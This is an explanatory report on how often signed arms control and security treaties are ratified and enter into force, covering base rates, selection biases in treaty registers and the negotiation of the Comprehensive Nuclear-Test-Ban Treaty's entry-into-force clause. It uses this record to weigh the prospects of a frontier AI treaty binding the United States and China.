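# How often signed security treaties are ratified and enter into force, and what this suggests for a frontier AI treaty

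## How a signed treaty becomes binding, and what a base rate measures

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Arms control and other security treaties limit the weapons that states may build, test, deploy or trade. Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to it. The state must also ratify the treaty, which normally requires domestic approval, and the treaty must receive the ratifications specified in its text before it enters into force. Some treaties never enter into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and some of them have not ratified it.

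A treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, would have to go through the same steps. Some researchers have proposed that states limit the development of such systems by binding agreement. Here, "frontier AI treaty" means such an agreement that includes at least the United States and China. The record of past security treaties is some evidence of how likely such a proposal is to become law, but it is easy to misread because the success rate depends heavily on which treaties one counts.

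### From proposal to entry into force

A treaty begins as a proposal from a government, an international body or private experts. If enough governments take it up, they negotiate a text. If the talks succeed, the negotiating states adopt the text. The glossary of South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines adoption as settling the text's form and content by voting, initialling or signing. Adoption alone does not bind a state to carry out the treaty.

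Signature comes next. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing a treaty that is subject to ratification authenticates the text and expresses willingness to continue the process, but does not establish consent to be bound. Lawyers call this a simple signature. A definitive signature binds the state at once. It is still common in bilateral treaties but rare in modern multilateral ones, according to the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of multilateral treaties. Newspapers often call the parties to a treaty its "signatories", which the legal scholar Bradley criticises in *Treaty Signature* (2011) because it blurs the distinction between signing a treaty and being bound by it.

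Domestic approval rules differ by country. In the United States, the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to give advice and consent. The British executive can conclude treaties largely on its own authority, though Parliament must legislate before they change domestic law. France and Germany require parliamentary approval only for certain categories of treaty. Approval is also separate from ratification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), senators vote on a resolution that empowers the President to ratify, and the President may still decline. A treaty the Senate never acts on can stay pending indefinitely, from one Congress to the next.

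Ratification is the act by which a state tells other states that it consents to be bound by a treaty. Two states normally exchange their instruments of ratification. In a treaty among many, each state deposits its instrument with a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty and its records, and the state's consent dates from that deposit. A state that never signed can often join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Once the treaty has the ratifications it needs, it enters into force, but only for the states that have consented.

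These steps can be years apart, as they were for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 2 April 2013, and the United States signed it that September. The treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification or accession. President Obama sent it to the Senate only in December 2016 (Galbraith, 2019, *President Trump "Unsigns" Arms Trade Treaty*), almost two years after it had become binding on other states. The Senate's Foreign Relations Committee took no further action.

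Signature and ratification were once less distinct. Under monarchies, Bradley explains, an envoy with full powers could bind the crown, and ratification merely confirmed that the envoy had acted with authority. After their revolutions, the United States and France reserved the right to decide whether to ratify a treaty after signing it. For much of the nineteenth century, the United States reminded other governments that its signature was not a promise to ratify. The general rule today is that signing a treaty does not oblige a state to ratify it. The interval between the two steps gives governments time to win legislative approval, pass the laws a treaty needs, or reconsider.

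### What a signatory owes in the meantime

A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty has one duty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the rules for making and applying treaties. Under Article 18, the state must do nothing that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", unless it has made clear that it will not join. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, as long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention but appears to accept Article 18 as customary law.

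The duty is narrow. Bradley concludes from the drafting history that a signatory need not comply even with a treaty's most important provisions. But it must not change the status quo in a way that wrecks the bargain, for example by destroying works of art it has agreed to return or fortifying a frontier zone it has agreed to demilitarise. Manfred Lachs, a Polish jurist who took part in the drafting, thought that a country would breach the duty if it signed a treaty with several others to reduce their armed forces and then enlarged its own before ratifying. On that view, a signatory to a weapons limit may keep the weapons it has but may not race to build more. There is almost no state practice to confirm exactly what the duty forbids, and Bradley doubts that it does much to stop a government from shaping a treaty it never intends to join.

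A signatory can end even this duty by letter. In May 2002 the Bush administration informed the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party to the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which the Clinton administration had signed in December 2000. The Trump administration did the same for the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2019, and Galbraith notes that its wording closely follows Article 18. Commentators call this "unsigning", but the signature is not removed. Years after the 2002 letter, the UN still listed the United States as a signatory of the Rome Statute, with a footnote. A count of signatures can therefore include states that have publicly renounced the treaty.

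Leaving a treaty after ratification usually takes longer. For example, the United States gave notice on 27 February 2026 that it was withdrawing from the UN climate convention, with effect one year later, as the convention requires (United Nations depositary notice, *United States of America*, 2026).

States that do not want to wait for entry into force can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Typical reasons are urgency and the wish to build trust, according to the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021) by the International Law Commission, the UN expert body that develops and codifies international law. Provisional application creates a binding obligation, so it is much stronger than the Article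 18 duty. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a state can end it simply by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

Security treaties have used provisional application in limited ways. The International Law Commission's collection of sample clauses includes one from a 1996 document on conventional armed forces in Europe, whose parties applied several sections provisionally from 31 May to 15 December of that year while approvals came in. The Arms Trade Treaty lets a state provisionally apply its core rules on prohibited and risky transfers from the day it signs. Syria declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, although the convention has no clause allowing this, and no party objected. The Commission stresses that provisional application is neither a substitute for entry into force nor a way around domestic procedures. A government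 that needs its legislature's consent to ratify a treaty may also need that consent to apply it provisionally.

### Four kinds of entry-into-force clause

A treaty's conditions for entry into force largely determine how long the interim after signature lasts and whether it ends. Four sets of conditions are common.

In a treaty between two states, both must ratify, and the treaty typically takes effect when they exchange instruments of ratification. Either state can therefore stop the treaty by doing nothing.

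Most multilateral treaties require a set number of ratifications, from any states, before they can enter into force. The number was two for a 1956 convention on slavery, forty for the tobacco convention of 2003 and sixty for the Rome Statute. A waiting period of between thirty days and twelve months usually follows. No single state can block such a treaty, but the treaty can enter into force without the states whose conduct matters most.

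Some treaties also specify which states must be among those that ratify. The statutes of an international centre for genetic engineering needed 24 states, including the host country. Other treaties require the ratifying states to account for a minimum share of, for example, emissions or consumption. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 parties, including industrialised states responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed eleven ratifications covering two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. According to the United Nations handbook, such conditions bring in the crucial states from the outset but normally delay entry into force. The Montreal Protocol, concluded in 1987, still met its target date of 1 January 1989. The International Cocoa Agreements required large shares of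 both exporters and importers, and five of the six agreements since 1972 had never definitively entered into force when the UN compiled the handbook.

The most demanding design lists specific states that must all ratify. The test-ban treaty's list of 44 states is the best-known case, but a list can be short. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, needed ratification only by its three original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. They signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

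The more states a treaty requires to ratify, the less likely it is that all of them will. If each has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, multiplying those chances gives a probability that all ratify of about 90 per cent for two states, 86 per cent for three and 10 per cent for 44. These figures illustrate the effect of a long list of required parties, but they cannot be used to predict the fate of a particular treaty because real governments do not decide independently. One may ratify because a rival has, or hold back until it does.

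### Base rates and denominators

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind in which an outcome occurred. Those cases are the reference class. If 30 of 40 comparable treaties entered into force, the base rate is 75 per cent. A forecaster might start from that figure, then adjust it for how the treaty being assessed differs from the others.

In an invented record, governments and experts proposed 100 security treaties. States signed 40 of them, governments sent 30 of those to their parliaments, and 24 entered into force. The difficulty in calculating a base rate is choosing the denominator, which here is the 40 signed treaties.

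| Treaties counted | Number | Entered into force | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Signed | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Sent to a parliament | 30 | 24 | 80% |

All three rates are correct, but each is calculated from a different set of treaties. The 80 per cent figure covers only treaties that governments thought worth submitting for approval, after the weakest candidates had dropped out. A forecast should use the rate for treaties that reached the same stage as the one being forecast. A frontier AI treaty is still a proposal, so the rate for signed treaties would overstate its chances.

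The best denominator would include proposals that never produced a text, but these are hard to count. *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2022), a standard list by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), omits them and orders its entries by the date on which states adopted or signed them.

A base rate depends on how success is defined as well as on the denominator. SIPRI counted 126 parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty at the start of 2022, and ten signatories that had never ratified it. The treaty counts as one success if the unit is the treaty, but it includes ten failures if the unit is the signature. Neither count quite suits a treaty meant to restrain a few powerful states, because the relevant outcome is whether those particular states are bound.

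The count also depends on when it is taken. The Vienna Convention opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980, so a survey in 1979 would have counted it as a failure. The companion convention of 1986, which covers treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the International Law Commission finished its guide in 2021. A rate without a deadline also counts a treaty that took two months and one that took a decade as equal successes, which makes it a poor guide when the technology changes faster than states ratify treaties.

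The choice of reference class also involves a trade-off between the number of cases and their similarity to a frontier AI treaty. The UN Secretary-General is depositary of more than six hundred multilateral treaties (United Nations, 2026). A rate based on all of them would include many, such as conventions on road traffic or customs, that have little in common with an arms agreement between rivals. Four close precedents would be more comparable, but a single different outcome would change the rate by 25 percentage points.

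### Adoption as one factor in a product

How much a proposed treaty can be expected to reduce a risk depends on three things: whether it comes to bind the states it needs, whether they obey it, and how much their obedience lowers the risk. In simplified form,

expected risk reduction = P(adoption) × P(compliance, given adoption) × risk reduction, given both.

The formula leaves out partial compliance and any good that an unratified treaty might do, for instance by changing what governments regard as acceptable. Halving any one factor halves the result. Only the first factor, the adoption link, is at issue here. Despite its name, it has little to do with the adoption of a text at the end of negotiations. An AI treaty that entered into force among fifty states without the United States or China would count as a failure on this measure.

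The adoption link is the chance that the necessary states sign a text, multiplied by the chance that, once they have signed, they all ratify it and it enters into force in time. Lists of signed agreements are evidence only for the second chance. If that chance were 80 per cent and the chance of signature were 10 per cent, the adoption link would be 8 per cent, and a forecaster who used the historical 80 per cent for the whole link would overstate the treaty's expected benefit tenfold.

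## What the datasets of arms control agreements count

By SIPRI's classification, states have opened 17 arms control treaties to all countries since 1945. Sixteen have entered into force, typically a little over a year and a half after they opened for signature. Larger datasets mostly measure other things, such as how many signatories ratified or how long an agreement lasted.

### The gap between signature and ratification

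The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. The centre, part of Uppsala University, released the database in June 2024 and enlarged it a year later. *Signed but Not Sealed*, published by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues in June 2026, analyses 128 of these agreements. It examines the "ratification gap", the states that have signed a treaty but not ratified it.

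A handful of agreements account for most of the gap. The Arms Trade Treaty has the largest gap in absolute numbers, at 33 states, or 25 per cent. The gap is 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and 28 per cent for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017. A closing note gives newer totals of 25 of 143 states for the Arms Trade Treaty and 21 of 95 for the nuclear ban, which work out at 17 and 22 per cent. The old and new figures for the Arms Trade Treaty may not be comparable, because 33 states at 25 per cent implies about 130 signatories, so the total of 143 probably includes states that joined by accession without signing.

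Andersson Sundén and colleagues give no average gap for all 128 agreements, and no figures for how long ratification took. An average would be hard to interpret. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, has a gap of 100 per cent because its negotiators made it a political agreement so that the United States Senate would not have to approve it. The database also seems to include pledges by single states. Schwab restricted it to bilateral and multilateral agreements before analysing it in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, another project from the same workshop.

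The gap is also a poor guide to whether a treaty takes effect. SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023) lists 176 ratifications of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and ten signatories that had not ratified, a gap of 10 in 186, or 5 per cent, yet the treaty is not in force. The Outer Space Treaty has a gap five times as large and entered into force within nine months. The signatories that have not ratified it are states such as Botswana, Honduras and Lesotho, while the United States, Russia and China are all parties. The signatories that have not ratified the test-ban treaty include the United States and China, and it cannot enter into force without them.

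The Uppsala team also tested whether a treaty's design predicts its gap, comparing agreements by the number of verification mechanisms, by whether they had procedures for compliance and disputes, and by whether they were bilateral or multilateral. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. Treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak. The team concludes that domestic politics probably matters more than design, but it bases this on earlier literature and individual cases, since the dataset has no measure of domestic politics. The test also covers only the share of signatories that ratify, and a design feature could leave that share unchanged while still determining whether one indispensable state joins.

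### Agreements proposed and agreements that lasted

The dataset behind *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, may include proposals as well as signed treaties. According to its one-sentence public description, it includes "all arms control agreements proposed since 1945" with their dates of signature and entry into force "(if applicable)".

The wording allows two readings. If "if applicable" refers to both dates, some of the agreements have no date of signature, and the dataset includes texts that no state ever signed. If it refers only to entry into force, "proposed" may just mean "concluded", and the dataset is another list of signed treaties. The second reading better fits the purpose of the research, since Kreps's 2018 article is about why states make some nuclear agreements more legally binding than others, which can be studied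 with finished texts alone. One way to check would be to see whether the dataset includes the freeze on nuclear arms that the United States and the Soviet Union discussed in 1964 but never agreed. Until someone settles which reading is right, the dataset cannot be used to calculate how often proposals succeed.

William Lippert's *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (2024) examines a smaller and better documented set of 22 agreements between rivals, from the end of the First World War to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. Lippert counted 13 (59 per cent) as successful, five (23 per cent) as partly successful and four (18 per cent) as unsuccessful. He scored each agreement from 0 to 1 according to how many years it lasted, whether states still carry it out, and whether its parties went to war with each other and why, so these percentages are not ratification rates. The 1921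 convention that demilitarised the Åland Islands in the Baltic scored 1, and the Anglo-German naval treaty of 1935 scored 0.

All 22 agreements took effect, so a rate of entry into force calculated from this set would be 100 per cent. The set also includes ceasefires and peace terms that victors imposed on defeated states, and neither faced the same political hurdles as a treaty negotiated in peacetime. The closest cases to a bargain between today's great powers are the peacetime treaties that limited rivals' national forces without giving an outside body authority to run them. Lippert puts four in this group: the London naval treaties, the Anglo-German treaty, the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty). None scored above 0.6. All four had entered into force, so whatever went wrong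 happened afterwards.

### Universal treaties since 1945

SIPRI's lists make it possible to calculate a rate directly. The table below shows every treaty since 1945 that SIPRI lists as universal, meaning open to all states, except protocols and amendments to earlier treaties. The delay runs from the day the treaty opened for signature to the day it entered into force. The last column shows whether the United States and China were both parties at the start of 2023.

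| Treaty | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Delay in days | US and China both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | 9 Dec 1948 | 12 Jan 1951 | 764 | Yes |
| Fourth Geneva Convention (civilians in war) | 12 Aug 1949 | 21 Oct 1950 | 435 | Yes |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1 Dec 1959 | 23 Jun 1961 | 570 | Yes |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 66 | No |
| Outer Space Treaty | 27 Jan 1967 | 10 Oct 1967 | 256 | Yes |
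| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 Jul 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 612 | Yes |
| Seabed Treaty (nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 11 Feb 1971 | 18 May 1972 | 462 | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 Apr 1972 | 26 Mar 1975 | 1,080 | Yes |
| Environmental Modification Convention | 18 May 1977 | 5 Oct 1978 | 505 | Yes |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 3 Mar 1980 | 8 Feb 1987 | 2,533 | Yes |
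| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 10 Apr 1981 | 2 Dec 1983 | 966 | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 1,567 | Yes |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 Sep 1996 | Not in force | – | No |
| Anti-Personnel Mine Convention | 3 Dec 1997 | 1 Mar 1999 | 453 | No |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 3 Dec 2008 | 1 Aug 2010 | 606 | No |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 3 Jun 2013 | 24 Dec 2014 | 569 | No |
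| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 20 Sep 2017 | 22 Jan 2021 | 1,220 | No |

Sixteen of the 17 treaties, or 94 per cent, are in force. This figure is imprecise because there are so few cases. If the 17 were a random sample from a larger population of treaties, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 71 to almost 100 per cent.

The median of the 16 known delays is 588 days, or about 19 months, midway between the eighth delay (570 days) and the ninth (606 days). The mean is higher, at 792 days, because a few treaties took very long. The choice of starting date makes little difference. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a report that tracks the nuclear ban treaty, dates the treaty's adoption to 7 July 2017, some ten weeks before it opened for signature. Counting from adoption for that treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty would raise the median to 609 days. The results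 also change little if the first two treaties in the table, which are more about conduct in war than about weapons, are left out. The share in force is then 14 of 15, or 93 per cent, and the median is still 588 days.

The median leaves out the one treaty that never entered into force. Rates with a deadline include it:

| Time since opening for signature | Treaties in force | Share of 17 |
|---|---|---|
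| One year | 2 | 12% |
| Two years | 10 | 59% |
| Three years | 13 | 76% |
| Five years | 15 | 88% |

The two-year figure is well below the final 94 per cent, and these times are measured from when the text is ready to sign, so they exclude the years of negotiation. Amending a treaty can take longer than making one. States adopted an amendment to the convention on nuclear material in July 2005, and it entered into force in May 2016.

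The rate in the last column is lower still, with the United States and China both parties to 11 of the 17 treaties (65 per cent). All 11 opened for signature in 1993 or earlier. Of the five treaties opened since then, four are in force, but none binds both countries. Most of the treaties in the table can enter into force without any particular great power joining, which partly explains why so many of them have done so.

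### Failures missing from the registers

SIPRI (2026) lists 35 agreements in force on 1 January 2026, including regional and bilateral ones, and two that are not yet in force: the test-ban treaty and a 1999 agreement to adapt the CFE Treaty. The share in force (35 of 37, or 95 per cent) can't be used as a success rate for arms control as a whole, because the list omits treaties that were signed but abandoned before they entered into force. Two examples are SALT II of 1979 and START II of 1993, treaties on long-range nuclear weapons that Washington and Moscow signed and later gave up on.

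This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group only by the members that survived. A register of treaties in force is meant to show which rules apply today, so it leaves out treaties that never entered into force.

The bias affects even careful lists. In June 1925 states signed two agreements in Geneva on the same day. The protocol against the use of poison gas entered into force in 1928. The convention to supervise the international arms trade needed 14 ratifications and never entered into force, because many of the 16 states that deposited ratifications had made them conditional on ratification by others. The 2022 edition of SIPRI's annex begins with the gas protocol and omits the convention, while the 2023 edition includes both. Extending the table back to 1925 gives 17 of 18 treaties in force (94 per cent) without the convention, and 17 of 19 (89 per cent) with it.

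Registers also omit treaties that took effect and later ended. The INF Treaty, for example, operated for three decades but is missing from the 2026 list. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert 2025) gives the legal status of a longer set of 29 European agreements. Ten are still in force, 18 have lapsed or been suspended or replaced, and one, the adapted CFE agreement, never entered into force. So 28 of the 29, or 97 per cent, took effect. A register that omitted the 18 former treaties would show ten in force and one pending, a rate of 91 per cent. A register can therefore understate or overstate the true rate, depending on whether it omits more expired successes or more failures.

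The one agreement among the 29 that never entered into force is not among the 22 in Lippert's earlier article, though he mentions it there as a reason why the CFE Treaty unravelled. Excluding it makes sense in a study of how long agreements last, but anyone who used the 22 to estimate the chance of entry into force would find no failures.

### Agreements that states never reached

All the rates so far cover only treaties that states had negotiated and signed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that such treaties are the exception and that states usually arm without agreed limits. It cites military spending of $2.7 trillion in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of world output. When two rivals both build up their forces, they often end up poorer and in much the same relative position, so a deal to limit arms should leave both better off.

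Coe and Vaynman think the fear that the other side will cheat in secret only partly explains the lack of deals, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. But inspectors also learn other things. A visit to check that a military base has no banned missiles may reveal how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore be intrusive enough to catch cheating but not so intrusive that it endangers the state that allows it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

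They set it out in a mathematical model of two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each period the first state can pay a cost *k* to try to build a new weapon, and it succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, the watching state still detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, a deal can hold only if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

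Here *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the new weapon would be worth to the cheater, compared with being punished. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapon appears or because the other state detects the attempt. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

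In an invented example, *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 20 and *k* is 1. If the weapon is worth 50, the deal holds as long as monitoring detects at least 11 per cent of failed attempts. If the weapon is more decisive, and so worth 150, the minimum rises to 67 per cent.

That is the lower limit on monitoring. The upper limit is the point at which the watching state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If satellites and spies alone can meet the lower limit, states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, they need a level of inspection between the two limits. When the lower limit is above the upper one, no such level exists and there is no deal. Coe and Vaynman expect this to happen most often with weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, and in secretive states that keep other military secrets at the same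 sites.

The arms talks between the world wars fit the theory well. The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties, which had no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain did not want inspectors to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

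During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes failed to reach an agreement and later succeeded on a similar subject. The freeze talks of 1964 failed, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced agreements after satellites had made missile silos visible from space. Satellites were not enough to monitor intermediate-range missiles, which moved around on trucks. In the first round of talks on these missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections on their own territory either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the two sides agreed to much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

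Their example of a deal that was never reached is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites the inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his bodyguard service, and the United States was trying to overthrow him at the time.

These cases are good evidence that the trade-off has blocked agreements between serious rivals, but they do not show how often, because Coe and Vaynman do not count failed negotiations. The three settings they chose differ widely in period and weapons, and they estimate that the arms races in those settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. Other scholars have put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a deal only because the other side will not accept monitoring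 strict enough to satisfy them. That may be true of the cases they studied, but three settings are too few to establish it in general.

Lippert's thesis gives a rough measure of how unevenly arms control agreements are spread over time. He counts 37 conventional arms control agreements in Europe since 1919, treating the peace treaties of the two world wars separately. Twenty-nine date from four periods, covering about a third of the time, when he judges in hindsight that governments were optimistic about the international order. Three date from 1948 to 1986, and two from after 2001. Many of the agreements in the optimistic periods set terms for defeated countries. Even so, the number of agreements signed has varied much more than the share of signed agreements that take effect.

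This kind of selection may also explain why the Uppsala team found that stricter verification does not make states less likely to ratify. If governments refuse to sign treaties whose inspections they consider dangerous, the strict treaties they do sign are those whose inspections they could already accept. Strict and lenient treaties would then have similar ratification rates, even if demands for inspection had ended many negotiations before there was a treaty to sign.

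## The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans nuclear explosions of any size anywhere, is the only treaty on SIPRI's universal list that has never entered into force. It has 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and 179 states have ratified it. But nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, listed in its Annex 2, have not. Under Article XIV, the treaty would take effect 180 days after the last of the 44 ratified, as the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) explains.

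### How negotiators arrived at 44 states

The Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, negotiated the treaty from January 1994 to August 1996. The Conference works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Rebecca Johnson, an analyst who followed the talks, recounts them in *Unfinished Business* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2009). Delegations left the entry-into-force clause until the end. Most expected it to be settled easily once the harder issues were resolved, as it had been in the Chemical Weapons Convention talks a few years earlier.

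The ban mattered mainly for eight states. Five were the nuclear-weapon states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, had stayed outside the NPT and had nuclear weapons or the means to make them. Almost all other governments had already given up such weapons by treaty. In March 1996 the British delegation informally suggested a formula that described exactly these eight, which few liked. Japan and South Africa feared that it would give India, Israel and Pakistan a recognised nuclear status. Egypt and other Arab governments would accept nothing that seemed to legitimise Israel's nuclear programme. India and Israel objected that the formula singled them out. Israel was willing to appear on a list of more than 40 states, however, and a list that long could include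 all eight without singling them out.

Britain, Russia and China insisted that all eight must ratify before the treaty entered into force. The British government saw the treaty chiefly as a barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Its ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a clause requiring only a set number of ratifications offered "no guarantee of adherence by all—or indeed any" of the countries that mattered. A British minister gave Parliament much the same reason in June 1996 (Hansard, 1996). *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo, 2014) quotes Russia's ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, as saying that a treaty in force without the key players might become "a caricature of itself". China wanted the treaty to bind India, a potential military rival. Pakistan also wanted India bound, and Egypt wanted Israel bound.

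British officials theorized that Pakistan could safely sign, because under the clause the treaty would not bind it until India had ratified. They thought India would then be alone outside the treaty and would dislike its isolation enough to join. But neither country signed.

Many states, including Australia, Japan, Canada, Germany and Mexico, wanted a more flexible entry-into-force clause. The American analyst George Perkovich warned in early June 1996 that making the treaty depend on India was self-defeating if India was unlikely to sign. The United States took a middle position. It wanted all five nuclear-weapon states to be required parties but thought a long list was risky, and it suggested that a conference of ratifying states could waive the remaining conditions after two years. Later the American delegation tried to use the issue as a bargaining chip in talks with Russia and China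 about inspections.

The chair of the negotiations, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, had to produce a text before a September deadline. His first full draft, on 28 May, required ratification by the 37 states that would host a main seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory in the treaty's monitoring network. He meant this as a placeholder that would push delegations to find something better. But Russia said it was satisfied and treated the clause as final, and China and Pakistan quickly endorsed it. The clause was intended to draw India in, but on 26 June India withdrew its stations from the network in protest, ending its practical cooperation with the treaty.

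Ramaker had proposed a compromise on 20 June. If the listed states had not all ratified within five years, the treaty would enter into force with 75 ratifications from any states, unless one of the ratifying states asked for a conference to decide the matter. Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan rejected this at once. At the end of the month the British government told Weston to be more flexible, apparently after President Clinton had raised the issue with Prime Minister John Major, but the instruction came too late.

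The text of 28 June replaced the 37 states with the 44 that were participating members of the Conference on 18 June 1996 and appeared on the IAEA's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The word "participating" excluded Yugoslavia, which the Conference had barred from taking part. It also excluded Iraq; the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify.

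It is unclear whether Britain, Russia and China would have rejected a more flexible treaty. A former American official told Johnson that, at the height of the deadlock, Russia sent Washington a memo proposing that the five nuclear-weapon states conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If that recollection is accurate, Russia did not regard India's ratification as essential. Few negotiators in Geneva knew about the memo.

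### India's veto and the move to the General Assembly

India had called for a test ban as early as 1954, but by 1996 it was debating whether to test its own weapons. It argued that a ban would preserve the lead of the five nuclear-weapon states unless they also agreed to disarm by a fixed date, and it proposed a ten-year limit. On 20 June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference that India could not subscribe to the draft and would accept no wording that affected its sovereign right to decide. India also argued that the entry-into-force clause was unprecedented and contrary to customary international law, according to *History of the Treaty*, an account by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

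Ramaker stated for the record that the clause left every state free to sign or not. He was legally right, since it imposed no duty on India, but it made India politically answerable for whether everyone else's treaty took effect, at a time when the Indian press was following the talks daily. Anger also played a part. At a crowded evening meeting on 26 June, Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose replied that India was no longer a colony.

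In August India proposed that the treaty enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it, and appeared to drop its demand that this wait for a disarmament timetable. It also warned that it would block any text that made India's ratification a condition for entry into force. Other delegations feared that reopening the text would undo the agreement. India blocked consensus on the treaty and then, with Iran's support, on a procedural report that did not include the treaty.

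Supporters of the treaty bypassed the Conference. In the last minutes of its final session on the subject, the Belgian ambassador asked it to issue the text as an official document. Hours later Australia asked the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to take up the treaty. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three (Bhutan, India and Libya), with five abstentions. India had failed to block the text, but it could still prevent the treaty from entering into force. Ghose told the Assembly that India would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later".

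The table below compares the treaty's entry-into-force clause with others that governments and the chair proposed. The last column shows whether the ratifications received by 2026 would have satisfied each clause.

| Proposal | Ratifications required | Satisfied by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Any 30 states | Yes |
| Australia and Indonesia | Any 60 states | Yes |
| India (August 1996) | Any 65 states | Yes |
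| Ramaker (20 June 1996) | All states with a main monitoring station or laboratory or, after five years, any 75 | Probably |
| Sweden (1993) | 40 states, including the five nuclear-weapon states | No |
| United States | The five nuclear-weapon states and others, with a possible waiver for the others | No |
| Russia | 65 states, including all with nuclear reactors or research programmes | No |
| United Kingdom and France (initially) | All members of the Conference | No |
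| Treaty as adopted | The 44 Annex 2 states | No |

By July 2002, 93 states had ratified, so any of the first three clauses would have brought the treaty into force within six years. The comparison assumes that governments would have signed and ratified at the same pace under a different clause. Even then, only the clauses that do not require ratification by the United States or China would have brought the treaty into force. A more flexible clause would have given the other parties a working treaty with inspections, but neither country would have had to join it.

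Johnson argues that early entry into force would have made both more likely to join. The NPT took effect in 1970 without China and France, and both joined in 1992. If it had required every nuclear-capable state to join first, it would probably never have entered into force. Early entry into force lets pressure on holdouts build up, but the example also supports the opposite view. China and France took 22 years to join, and India, Israel and Pakistan are still outside the NPT after more than half a century.

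### Where ratification stands

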